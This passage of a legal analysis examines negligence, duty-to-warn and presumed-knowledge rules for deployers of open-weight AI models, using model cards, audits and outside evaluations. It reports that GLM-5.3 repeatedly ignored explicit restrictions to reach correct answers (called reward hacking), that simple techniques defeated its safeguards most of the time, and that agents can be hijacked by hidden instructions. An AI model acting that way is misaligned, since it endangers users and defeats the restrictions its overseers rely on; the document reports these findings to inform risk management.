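Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, takes the opposite position from Choi. Wu would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems from liability to encourage open-source AI, while conceding that openness may increase misuse. Few prominent open-weight models would qualify, because many come from companies with commercial interests and most are not fully open source.

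The better argument for leniency is that open release benefits many people who never pay the developer, such as safety researchers and security teams. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts should consider these benefits and could sometimes rule that no duty exists. But the benefits are a weak reason to excuse a missing warning, since a developer can release the weights and describe their hazards too. The main exception is when a full description of a hazard would help an attacker. The developer may then reasonably disclose the risk without the details an attacker could use.

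Licence disclaimers don't always prevent liability either. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that many common law jurisdictions refuse to enforce them against claims of fraud or gross negligence, and the hospital's patient never agreed to the licence anyway. The same article warns that people who redistribute material with a known problem, such as a security flaw in a software library, may become liable themselves. A modifier who reads about a hazard in the original card and then uploads a new version without mentioning it runs that risk.

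### Warnings after release

People learn most of what they know about a model after its release. Section 10 of the Third Restatement requires a commercial distributor to warn later if a reasonable person in its position would. It sets four conditions that must all be met.

| Condition in section 10 | How it applies to open weights |
|---|---|
| The distributor knows or should know of a substantial risk of harm. | Outside tests and user reports can reveal one months after release. |
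| It can identify people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk. | The developer has no customer list, but it can identify some modifiers through the host. |
| It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning. | It can edit the model card, and deployers can add a filter or switch models. |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning. | Editing the card costs almost nothing, but tracing individual deployers could cost a lot. |

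Manufacturers dislike this duty because it has no obvious end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes the Restatement's two reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". The duty's acceptance was also uncertain in some states. Before one trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to order briefing on whether New Hampshire would recognise it.

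The duty to warn generally does not require a manufacturer to contact past customers whenever the technology improves, so a developer that releases a better-protected model next year would not have to write to everyone using the old one. But a developer can take on further duties, for example by promising to send users safety updates.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, the Hugging Face card for an open-weight model, contains a good example of a late notice. Mistral AI reported that an error in the original configuration file had made the model perform worse on long inputs. It had fixed the file, but compressed copies that other people had made using the old one were still affected, so it asked users to switch to the correct version. Mistral AI presented this as a performance bug, but it could easily be a safety problem for a hospital whose patients have long medical histories.

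The same page lists 34 compressed versions and 13 fine-tuned ones, and Mistral AI could contact the people who uploaded them. It also records about 91,000 downloads in a month, but most of the people who downloaded the model will remain unknown.

A correction posted on a model card reaches only deployers who return to the page, but it seems fair to expect them to check for changes, because a weekly script to do this costs almost nothing to run. A hospital still using the model should therefore be presumed to know about a correction that has been on the card for several months, even if it last read the card on the day it downloaded the weights.

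### Would anyone have acted on the warning?

An injured person must also prove that the missing warning caused the injury. This is difficult because it requires proving what someone would have done if they had been warned.

Some states help claimants by applying a heeding presumption. *Are My Warnings Enough?* (Jacobson, 2022), a paper for lawyers who defend manufacturers, explains that once a claimant shows that a warning was inadequate, the law presumes that he would have followed an adequate one. In other states, the claimant has to prove that he would have followed it. Critics object that no study shows the presumption leads to better warnings.

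Ramakrishnan describes it as one of several ways judges make causation easier to prove. Another comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). If an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

The person hurt by an open-weight model is usually not the person who would have read the warning. If a hospital patient sues the developer, the dispute will be over whether the hospital would have acted on a better model card. Under a presumption in the patient's favour, the court would assume that the hospital would have added a nurse's check. The developer could try to rebut this with evidence of how the hospital actually behaved.

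The developer can then use the hospital's download log to argue that better wording would have changed nothing, because nobody was going to read the card. That argument works against a complaint about the card's contents but is weaker against one about where the warning appeared, since the patient can reply that a notice in the download process would have reached someone. The later discussion of evidence on warnings covers whether people read model cards at all.

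A claimant may not even be able to identify the model. Ramakrishnan points out that the victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to show which model the attacker used if the model is open than if a company runs it on its own servers and can keep logs. He worries that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the riskier form of release. This is less of a problem in the hospital's case because the hospital knows which model it was running, which also makes the hospital easier to sue than the developer.

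### What audits of model cards have found

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the documentation for safety-related keywords, using risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

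| Item | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Information security was the most common topic, with keywords found for 288 models. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came next with 256, followed by harmful bias with 183. The amount of safety language depended mostly on who made the model. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the keywords, and Alibaba's Qwen cards contained few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it.

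Popular models were no better documented than others. Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation and found that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R-squared below 0.01). A deployer therefore can't assume that a popular model has a thorough card.

These figures don't show how many of the cards would count as adequate warnings, because a keyword count only detects whether a card mentions a topic. "We tested for biological risks and found none" and "we did not test for biological risks" would both count. A card can score well by repeating standard disclaimers. A sentence such as "the model leaves out about one symptom in 1,000" might score nothing, although the hospital would find it more useful than the rest of the page. The 75.2% is better read as an upper limit on the share of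 these cards that might contain a useful warning, and the true share could be far lower.

Less popular models appear to have much thinner documentation. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, studied 456,545 usable models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024. About 15.9% came with evaluation results from the developer, and only 2.2% with documentation of risks. The gap between 2.2% and 75.2% is partly due to different definitions and dates, but it also reflects the difference between the best-known models and the rest. The homework firm's model, with its four lines of text, is one of the lesser-known models.

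Chakraborti and colleagues then looked at a smaller sample of 7,902 open-source models. Developers who reported evaluations were also much more likely to document risks, which makes sense, since testing is how one finds them. But among 789 models entered on a popular leaderboard, higher-scoring models were less likely to have their risks and limitations documented. A deployer who chooses a model only by its leaderboard rank may therefore get one with worse warnings.

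Some model cards omit hazards because developers are confused about what to document. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. The developers were unsure what they ought to disclose, how to measure it, and who in the supply chain should document things like bias or the risks of a particular use. If the developer leaves a hazard to the modifier and the modifier leaves it to the deployer, nobody documents it. So a deployer shouldn't treat a hazard's absence from a model card as evidence that the model is safe.

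### A vague warning and a specific one

Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers, and they give the example "may generate harmful content". Such a line leaves out how the developer tested the model, what failures it saw and under what conditions the safeguards gave way. Compare it with this invented entry:

> In 20,000 simulated patient interviews in English, the model's summary left out a reported symptom 20 times. Ten of these omissions occurred in the 2,000 interviews where the patient reported more than six symptoms. We did not test other languages.

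The vague line should add almost nothing to what the law presumes the hospital to know, because the hospital already knew that language models can produce bad output, and a missing symptom isn't ordinarily "harmful content". If the patient with chest pain sued, the developer could not fairly point to that line as its warning, any more than the polish manufacturer could rely on "may be harmful".

The same words matter more for the homework firm, because it plans to offer the model to 11-year-olds. The firm can infer from "may generate harmful content" that its chatbot needs some kind of filter, but not that a particular role-play prompt defeats the model's refusals, and a court should not presume that the firm knew about that prompt.

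With the specific entry, the hospital should know that the model leaves out a symptom in about one interview in 1,000, the rate behind the $250,000 annual loss in the earlier example. It should also know that long lists of symptoms are riskier, so it can take a cheaper precaution. If a tenth of its 50,000 patients report more than six symptoms, those 5,000 interviews would produce about 25 omissions a year, half of the total. If a nurse's second check costs $40,000 for all patients, checking only this group would cost about $4,000 and address $125,000 of the expected loss. A hospital that read that entry and did nothing would have a very hard time defending itself.

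The sentence about other languages also puts a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients on inquiry notice, because it gives the hospital a specific reason to test the model in Spanish. Neither the hospital nor the developer yet knows whether the model does worse in Spanish.

There is also a policy reason not to treat vague statements as notice of every hazard they might cover. If they counted as notice, a developer could protect itself with one sentence and no testing, while a developer that published exact failure rates would give claimants evidence against it. Ramakrishnan already expects liability to discourage developers from investigating risks, and rewarding vagueness would discourage them further.

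Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record which other models influenced a model's training, how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and how it behaves under realistic misuse. To avoid an endless list of disclosures, they aim for enough detail to put downstream users on notice, which is close to what the duty to warn requires.

### Cards that assign responsibility to the deployer

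Some model documents deal with safety mainly by telling deployers that it is their job. Mistral Medium 3.5 has an undeserved reputation for this. *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, a page from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, lists a clause in the model's card that makes deployers primarily responsible for safety. But the service notes that it paraphrased the wording and inferred this allocation of responsibility from the usual conventions for open-weight cards.

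The card on Hugging Face contains no such clause and no section on safety or limitations. Its only restriction on use, apart from the licence's terms for companies with large revenue, forbids using the model in a way that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights". Mistral AI also has a shorter card on its documentation site. ConductAtlas (2026) captured the shorter card's text twice in July and found two sentences and a list of features. According to the service's version history, the card still had only two sentences on 23 September. A compliance officer who relied on the summary would have expected a clause that neither card contains. A deployer should therefore read the card itself, which is free and takes a few minutes.

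NVIDIA, which hosts the same model, does assign responsibility in its card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* (2026). It calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and tells those who build on the model to "ensure this model meets requirements for the relevant industry and use case". It also recommends further testing with data from the intended use. But every entry describing the data used for testing and evaluation reads "Undisclosed", so the hospital can't learn from the card what to check for.

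Under section 388, a supplier has to tell users about the dangerous condition or the facts that make danger likely. A sentence about who is responsible gives them neither. If a garage knows that a car's brakes fail in heavy rain, it has to tell the buyer. From a note saying that he is responsible for checking the brakes, he learns that he should have them checked, but not that they fail in heavy rain. The note also doesn't end the garage's responsibility to a pedestrian, who never saw it. Similarly, a developer and a deployer may agree on which of them will bear a loss, but they can't sign away the patient's claim. In most cases the developer and deployer have no contract anyway. A developer may sometimes rely on a knowledgeable deployer to pass a warning on to users, but it has to warn the deployer first.

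Acceptable use policies have a similar weakness. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are sceptical of terms that a company merely links to, unless the user had actual or constructive notice of them. A policy that fails as a contract can still alert deployers to a possible hazard. If a developer forbids medical use, a hospital should ask why, and it would look careless if it didn't. But the hospital can't learn from the ban alone that the model omits symptoms.

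A line assigning responsibility should therefore count against a deployer, but only to a limited extent. After reading NVIDIA's card, the hospital can't claim it believed someone else had tested the model for patient intake. It is much harder to argue that the hospital should have known what a test would have revealed, because the line doesn't make the $50,000 in-house test any cheaper or give the hospital new reason to think this particular model drops symptoms. The hospital could still reasonably decline that test, provided it had first taken cheaper steps, such as reading outside testers' published results and trying the model on a few dozen of its own intake forms.

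## What outside evaluations and red-team reports put a deployer on notice of

Reading outside test results is one of the easier steps open to the hospital, but many models have few published results. For GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that the bank uses as a coding agent, at least four organisations published tests within about nine weeks of its release. What the bank should have known on a given day depends on which reports had been published by then, and on whether they describe a danger of the bank's own use or only of somebody else's.

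### What Z.AI disclosed at release

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned the same day that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. That puts their release at about 28 August. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, also dates the launch to August, after a two-week delay. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

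The earliest public warning came from the developer, Z.AI, which wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the model card on Hugging Face, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks, the model solved 105 of 869 tasks with two hours for each, and its predecessor GLM-5.2 solved 29. But in early September the card had no results on safeguards and no section on risks.

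In the card's footnotes, Z.AI says it limited which websites the agent could reach during several tests "to prevent the agent from cheating". A coding team would learn from this that agents sometimes take forbidden shortcuts, but not that GLM-5.3 does, since Z.AI describes a routine precaution and reports no cheating.

The bank could also have read about GLM-5.2, which shares its base model with GLM-5.3. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2 in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. In a summary published on 17 July, NIST (2026) noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick prompts well. A bank that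 read this in July had little reason to rely on GLM-5.3's refusals in September.

### Tests of hacking ability

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems. On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests, in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company restricts for fear of misuse, did so in 14%, AsiaOne reports.

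In late October, the security research firm Irregular released results from testing GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each a chain of steps through a simulated network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once. It used a foothold in one application to get into internal services, and it repaired its own tools when they failed. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though the two sets were not identical.

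Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark's grading tool runs the model's attack code and awards up to 16 points, with full marks for code that lets an attacker run any code they choose. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 3.37, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight flaws, and GLM-5.2 on none. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679. The institute cautioned that it had tested V8 alone, without the browser's other defences, and that the model might have seen published fixes or attack code in training.

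These findings matter most to a deployer that opens the model to strangers. A company that offers GLM-5.3 as a public coding assistant should expect some users to ask for attacks. The fact that attackers can download the weights anyway does not make this misuse unforeseeable. It may help the company argue that its service did not cause the harm done by a well-equipped criminal gang, which could have run the model itself. That argument is weaker for an amateur, because the model has 753 billion parameters and the service saves him from renting the expensive hardware needed to run it.

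The bank lets only its own programmers use the model, so the same findings matter much less to its decision to deploy. They still matter to the bank as a possible victim, since anyone can use GLM-5.3 to attack its systems, whether or not the bank uses the model. Japan's institute suggests that security teams use such results, alongside the usual severity scores, to decide which flaws to fix first. That is a good reason for every bank to review its patching, even if it uses no AI.

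Hacking ability does affect the bank's own risk in one respect, because an agent that can move through networks will do more damage if it misbehaves or an outsider gains control of it. In the Hand formula, the findings support a higher estimate of L, the size of the loss, but don't show that an accident is more probable.

### Tests of the safeguards

In Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested how well the model refuses harmful requests. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though the comparison favours Claude somewhat because Anthropic can run extra filters on its own servers. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular gave it.

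After these reports, a company offering the model to the public would struggle to defend relying on the model's refusals alone. It needs its own filters and some way of noticing abuse. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee estimated that an attacker with his own copy could remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

Weak refusals in one area of misuse are a reason to check others. Suppose the homework firm's chatbot turned out to be a modified GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested requests for help with cyberattacks, while the firm's concern is a pupil who wants to torment a classmate. The report would put the firm on inquiry notice, but it would not show that the chatbot writes abuse on request, which the firm could settle with a few hours of testing.

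### Tests of whether the model follows instructions

Irregular's most useful finding for the bank, which got less attention than the hacking results, was that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code word for word in tests that explicitly forbade it. The model used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, meaning that the model got the expected result by ignoring a restriction. In separate, earlier tests, Irregular asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source code. Those tests had no rule against using memorised code, and it contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, Pogorelec reports.

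The bank relies on such restrictions all day. Its programmers may tell the agent not to touch the payments tables or run anything on the live system. If the agent ignores these instructions when they keep it from finishing a task, it puts the bank's account holders at risk, even though nobody intended harm. Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it broader access.

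The evidence has limits, however. A ban on remembered code is an odd instruction and much less clear than "Do not delete this table", because a model may be poor at telling what it remembers from what it has worked out. The press accounts also give no rate, only the word "repeatedly", so the bank can't use them to put a value on P. The finding is a strong reason to test the agent against the bank's own rules, but not proof that it will break them. A more direct problem is that code copied word for word from an open-source project may carry licence terms that the bank hasn't noticed.

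Some findings about a model's behaviour would matter much less to the bank. Suppose a tester reported that a model sometimes reasoned about how its actions during training would shape later versions. That might matter a great deal to the developer and to modifiers who train the model further, but the bank does not train its model, and a coding team would have no obvious precaution to take. If the agent later deleted a table, the account holders' lawyers could quote the report but would have trouble explaining what the bank should have done about it.

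### What official reports disclose

Government evaluations vary in how relevant they are to a deployer's own use. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. They published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), four days before Moonshot AI's own deadline for releasing the weights, so a deployer could have read them before downloading the model.

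One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The two institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They noted that the network lacked features such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. They also said that, because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, so their overall estimate of its ability rested on a single benchmark and was less certain than usual.

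This assessment is much more precise than most model cards, and it is enough to put anyone offering Kimi K3 to the public on notice of misuse. But it covers only hacking, so it would not help a bank find out whether Kimi K3 obeys restrictions, or a hospital find out whether the model omits symptoms.

An older official evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), was broader and included tests of agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so that figure is mostly out of date. The evaluation still matters for the bank because it made hijacking a publicly documented hazard of agents from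 September 2025. In its July summary, NIST judged that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. That is mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3, although nobody should assume that further training preserved this resistance.

### Which testers to believe

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and the findings in its report favour its own products. Irregular sells testing, and its past customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI is part of a government that is openly competing with China in AI. The bank will probably never find a tester with no interest in the outcome, however long it waits.

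Agreement between testers with different interests is more informative. Z.AI published the main finding on its own model's hacking ability, and CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute all later found high ability too. A developer has a commercial reason to exaggerate ability, but it is unlikely to invent a danger and then delay its release because of it. The 64–100% range for defeating the safeguards comes from Anthropic alone, although Irregular's results are consistent with it. The finding on ignored instructions rests on Irregular's work, so the bank should test for the problem but need not treat the finding as settled.

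By 2 October the trade press had reported the Anthropic results, in Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, and Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. The House committees cited them again in November. Neither the press coverage nor the committees' citation added new evidence about the model, but they show that a bank's security staff could have come across the results without looking hard, which is relevant to constructive knowledge.

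Some published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber appear to conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, while CAISI estimated four. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, gave four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model. The disagreement hardly matters to a deployer, because on any of these estimates the model can write working attacks and the bank would take the same precautions.

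In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its weaker predecessor. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings in the software around the model, the score rose to 8.34. Z.AI's published score is equivalent to about 8.70, and CAISI's, which took the best of three tries on each task, was about 9.8. If the institute had published its first run without checking it, a deployer might have concluded from an official report that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless.

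A reassuring result therefore deserves more suspicion than an alarming one. Attack code that works in a test shows that the model can write such code, but a failure may only mean that someone set up the test badly. The institute also warned that a model may have an ability that a particular test failed to reveal.

Deployers also have to check which version a report covers. On 2 October the same institute reported that advanced attack ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been out for about a month. The report was accurate about GLM-5.2, but a bank running GLM-5.3 could not reasonably rely on it, particularly as CAISI's assessment of the newer model was already two weeks old.

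Testers who use a developer's hosted service may be testing the service's filters along with the model, so their results may not hold for a deployer who runs the weights alone. Irregular tested the officially released weights, so its results apply quite directly to the bank's unmodified copy.

In court, a report can serve as notice even if its accuracy is in doubt. The American hearsay rule excludes out-of-court statements when a party offers them to prove that they are true. It doesn't exclude Irregular's report when an account holder offers it only to show that the bank had a warning. He still needs other evidence that the agent ignores instructions, such as the bank's own logs.

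### What the bank should have known on three dates

Even a bank that reads bulletins needs time to find a report after it is published. CAISI's assessment came out on Thursday 17 September, so by Sunday 20 September the bank had had one full working day to find it. Irregular's results reached the press on Thursday 29 October, three days before 1 November.

| Date | What had become public | What a court should presume the bank knew |
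|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Z.AI's warning and model card, and official tests of GLM-5.2 | The model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and its safeguards can't replace the bank's own controls. |
| 20 September | CAISI's assessment, three days old | Almost nothing new, because Z.AI had already disclosed the main hazard. |
| 1 November | Anthropic's report (33 days old), Irregular's (3 days) and the Japanese institute's (2 days) | Simple techniques usually defeat the safeguards. The bank has probably not had long enough to learn that the model ignored instructions. |

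Proof of actual knowledge would override the presumption in the last row. If a member of the security team read about Irregular's tests on 30 October, the bank probably knew that day too. A Japanese report would also count more readily against a bank in Tokyo than against one in Ohio, at least until someone published an account in English.

English judges have had to set dates like these in cases about industrial deafness. In *Thompson v. Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers had lost their hearing over decades of noise. The judge held their employers at fault only from 1963, when the government published the pamphlet *Noise and the Worker*, and awarded damages only for the hearing lost after that. In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), about knitting factories, the UK Supreme Court accepted different dates for different employers. Two large groups that understood noise unusually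 well were at fault from January 1985, and an average employer only from January 1990. Both dates allowed time to put precautions in place.

The same approach would suit open-weight models, with days or weeks in place of years. The date of presumed knowledge should be the day of publication, plus the longest reasonable gap between checks for that kind of deployer, plus the time needed to respond. A bank running a powerful agent on internal systems ought to check at least weekly, so a court could fairly presume that it knew of Irregular's findings by about 5 November. The three-person homework firm might reasonably check once a month. A hospital's interval would fall somewhere between, depending on how it uses the model.

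### Deployments that began before the report

The bank might argue that it decided in early September, on the information available then. This is a good answer to anything that went wrong before the later reports. If the agent had deleted a table on 10 October after being told to leave it alone, Irregular's findings could not have warned the bank, and a court should ignore them.

It is a bad answer to an accident in December, because the bank has to take reasonable care for as long as it runs the agent, and it chooses every day to keep the agent running with the same permissions. An English court said in *Stokes v. Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a case about factory workers and cancer, that where knowledge is developing an employer "must keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". That reasoning applies regardless of when the employer installed the machines.

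The Hand formula shows how a report can change which precautions an existing deployment requires. Suppose the bank estimates a 0.1% chance per year that its agent will break a restriction and cause a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, or about $1,000 a week. Having a programmer approve every command that changes data would cost $5,000 a week, so the bank reasonably does without it. If the bank raises its estimate to 2% a year after reading Irregular's report, the expected loss rises to $1 million a year, or about $19,000 a week. The approval step is then worth its cost even if it prevents only half of the accidents.

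The bank could drop the approval step if two weeks of testing showed that the agent reliably obeyed its restrictions. The approval step should still come first, because it is easy to add and can start on the day someone reads the report.

A new report calls for a review when it describes a new hazard in the deployer's own kind of use, or makes a known hazard look much more likely or more serious. CAISI's assessment confirmed what Z.AI had already disclosed, so a bank that had taken the original warning seriously could note the assessment without starting a review.

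### Equifax and Log4j

Public alerts about software flaws are the closest existing model for this kind of notice. On 8 March 2017 a US government team warned companies, including the credit bureau Equifax, of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, free software that Equifax used on its website. According to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 2019 complaint, Equifax's security team told staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had, and a scan missed the vulnerable system. Attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the FTC, another federal agency and the states.

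Equifax could not say that it was unaware of the flaw, because it had received the alert and its staff had acted on it. The complaint concerned what happened next. Similarly, if a security analyst at the bank emails colleagues about Irregular's findings, the email establishes that the bank knew of the risk but does not reduce it. To reduce the risk, somebody has to change the agent's permissions.

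Researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a great many products. On 4 January 2022, less than four weeks after the flaw became public, the FTC warned that it would use its "full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers from this flaw or similar ones. The FTC directed the warning at companies using Log4j, most of which had no contract with the volunteers who maintained it. A deployer of free model weights is in much the same position as those companies.

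The two episodes show that an American regulator expects a business to find and act on a public alert about a free component within weeks. Neither is a precedent for a negligence claim. Equifax settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations, and the FTC was enforcing federal rules on unfair practices and customer data, which it can do without an injured claimant.

### Why a model flaw is harder to act on

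The Struts alert gave Equifax an identifier (CVE-2017-5638) and a list of affected versions. An engineer could search for the identifier, compare version numbers, install a fix and then confirm that the flaw was gone.

The finding that GLM-5.3 ignores instructions has no such identifier, so the bank's security staff may subscribe to a feed of numbered flaws and never see it. There is also no list of affected models. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, and nobody has published which of them behave the same way. The identifiers in the Japanese tests belong to flaws in V8, so they help the bank decide whether to update its browsers but not whether to restrict its agent.

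The bank also had no patch to install. It could limit the agent's access, add an approval step, monitor the agent's actions or switch to another model. Each option would have drawbacks, and none would remove the tendency from the weights. Even a careful test would show only how often the agent broke the rules on the tasks the bank tried.

Courts should be slower to presume that a deployer knew of a model's flaws than of a numbered software flaw, because reports of model flaws take more work to find and understand. What courts can demand of a deployer that knows of the flaw also differs. Leaving a critical patch uninstalled for months is hard to excuse, but a bank that reads that its agent may ignore instructions, removes the agent's power to change live data and keeps using it for everything else has made a reasonable choice, even though the flaw remains.

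## Knowledge presumed from membership of a trade

A court may conclude from a person's trade that they should have known of a danger, without pointing to a particular report. Under the sophisticated-user rule, a supplier need not warn people about dangers that their trade, training or experience should have taught them. For example, a company that makes electrical wire doesn't have to warn electricians about live wires, and an electrician can't plausibly say he needed the warning. If courts applied the rule to open-weight models, they would presume that a deployer knows what deployers generally know, but deployers may have very little knowledge in common.

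### The technician and the gas

The California Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Keith Johnson, an air-conditioning technician, had completed a year-long course and passed a five-part exam for the US Environmental Protection Agency's universal certificate, the highest available in his field. The certificate allowed him to work on large commercial systems and buy refrigerant for them.

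Many of those systems use the refrigerant R-22, which can break down into phosgene, a poisonous gas, when a flame heats it. This can happen when a technician brazes a pipe (joins it using heat) that still contains refrigerant. In 2002 Johnson brazed pipes on a unit that American Standard had made in 1965. He blamed phosgene from this kind of work for his pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and sued the company for failing to warn him.

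Johnson said he had never heard of phosgene. Since 1997 he had received a safety data sheet each time he bought R-22, and had sometimes read it, but he said he hadn't understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant. When he smelled something like fresh-cut grass, a sign of phosgene, he took no precautions.

Johnson lost without a trial because the court asked what technicians like him should have known rather than what he knew. The data sheet and the study guide for technicians warned that heating R-22 could produce dangerous substances. His own expert testified that technicians knew or should have known of the risk by 1965.

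The court looked at the group's knowledge because a manufacturer can't tell which technicians misread a manual or forgot their training. People who present themselves as trained "are saying to the world" that they have that knowledge, and a manufacturer may take them at their word. The court also worried that warning people about things they already know teaches them to ignore warnings.

The relevant date is the date of the injury, not the date of manufacture. A developer's defence could therefore grow stronger after release as deployers learn more about language models, even if the developer never updates its model card.

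### What the rule needs, and what deployers lack

Johnson belonged to a recognisable trade whose members shared a body of knowledge. They had to learn it for an exam, and it included the danger of heating R-22. A developer would have to prove the equivalent for deployers, because California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2023), puts the burden of proof on the supplier.

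Deployers are hard to describe as one trade. Williams and colleagues note that even those who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, and people who use a model unchanged are probably more varied still. Tobey reports in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that American courts have almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors and lawyers, so a developer can't rely on their professional status either. A presumption is still possible, since Johnson wasn't a professional in that sense. But air-conditioning technicians do roughly the same job, while a hospital, a bank and a homework firm may have nothing in common except that they downloaded a model.

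Under section 388 of the Restatement, a supplier's liability depends partly on whether it had reason to believe that users would recognise the danger. American Standard could expect the person repairing a large commercial unit to hold the certificate. A developer that publishes model weights can assume much less, because nobody has to pass an exam before downloading them. The model's size is still some evidence of what its users know. An organisation that runs a model as large as GLM-5.3 on its own servers probably employs engineers, whereas a small model may run on a teenager's laptop.

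Sharma (2025) argues for making AI engineering a true profession with self-governing institutions. If that profession required an exam, passing it could give engineers the certificate they now lack, but the exam wouldn't help with deployers that employ no engineers.

Even a trade certificate is weak evidence that its holder knew of a hazard if the training didn't cover it. Patrick Scott owned four service stations, held several certifications as a mechanic and developed mesothelioma after years of working with brakes and clutches that contained asbestos. *Another California Decision Rejects Application of the Sophisticated User Doctrine*, an account of *Scott v. Ford Motor Co.* (2014) by the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, explains that Ford could not use the sophisticated user defence because it had no evidence that mechanics' training covered the risk in the 1960s and 1970s. A defence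 expert testified that a major scientific conference in 1969 had concluded that brake linings were not a hazard. The court added that a large international manufacturer could discover things that a local mechanic could not.

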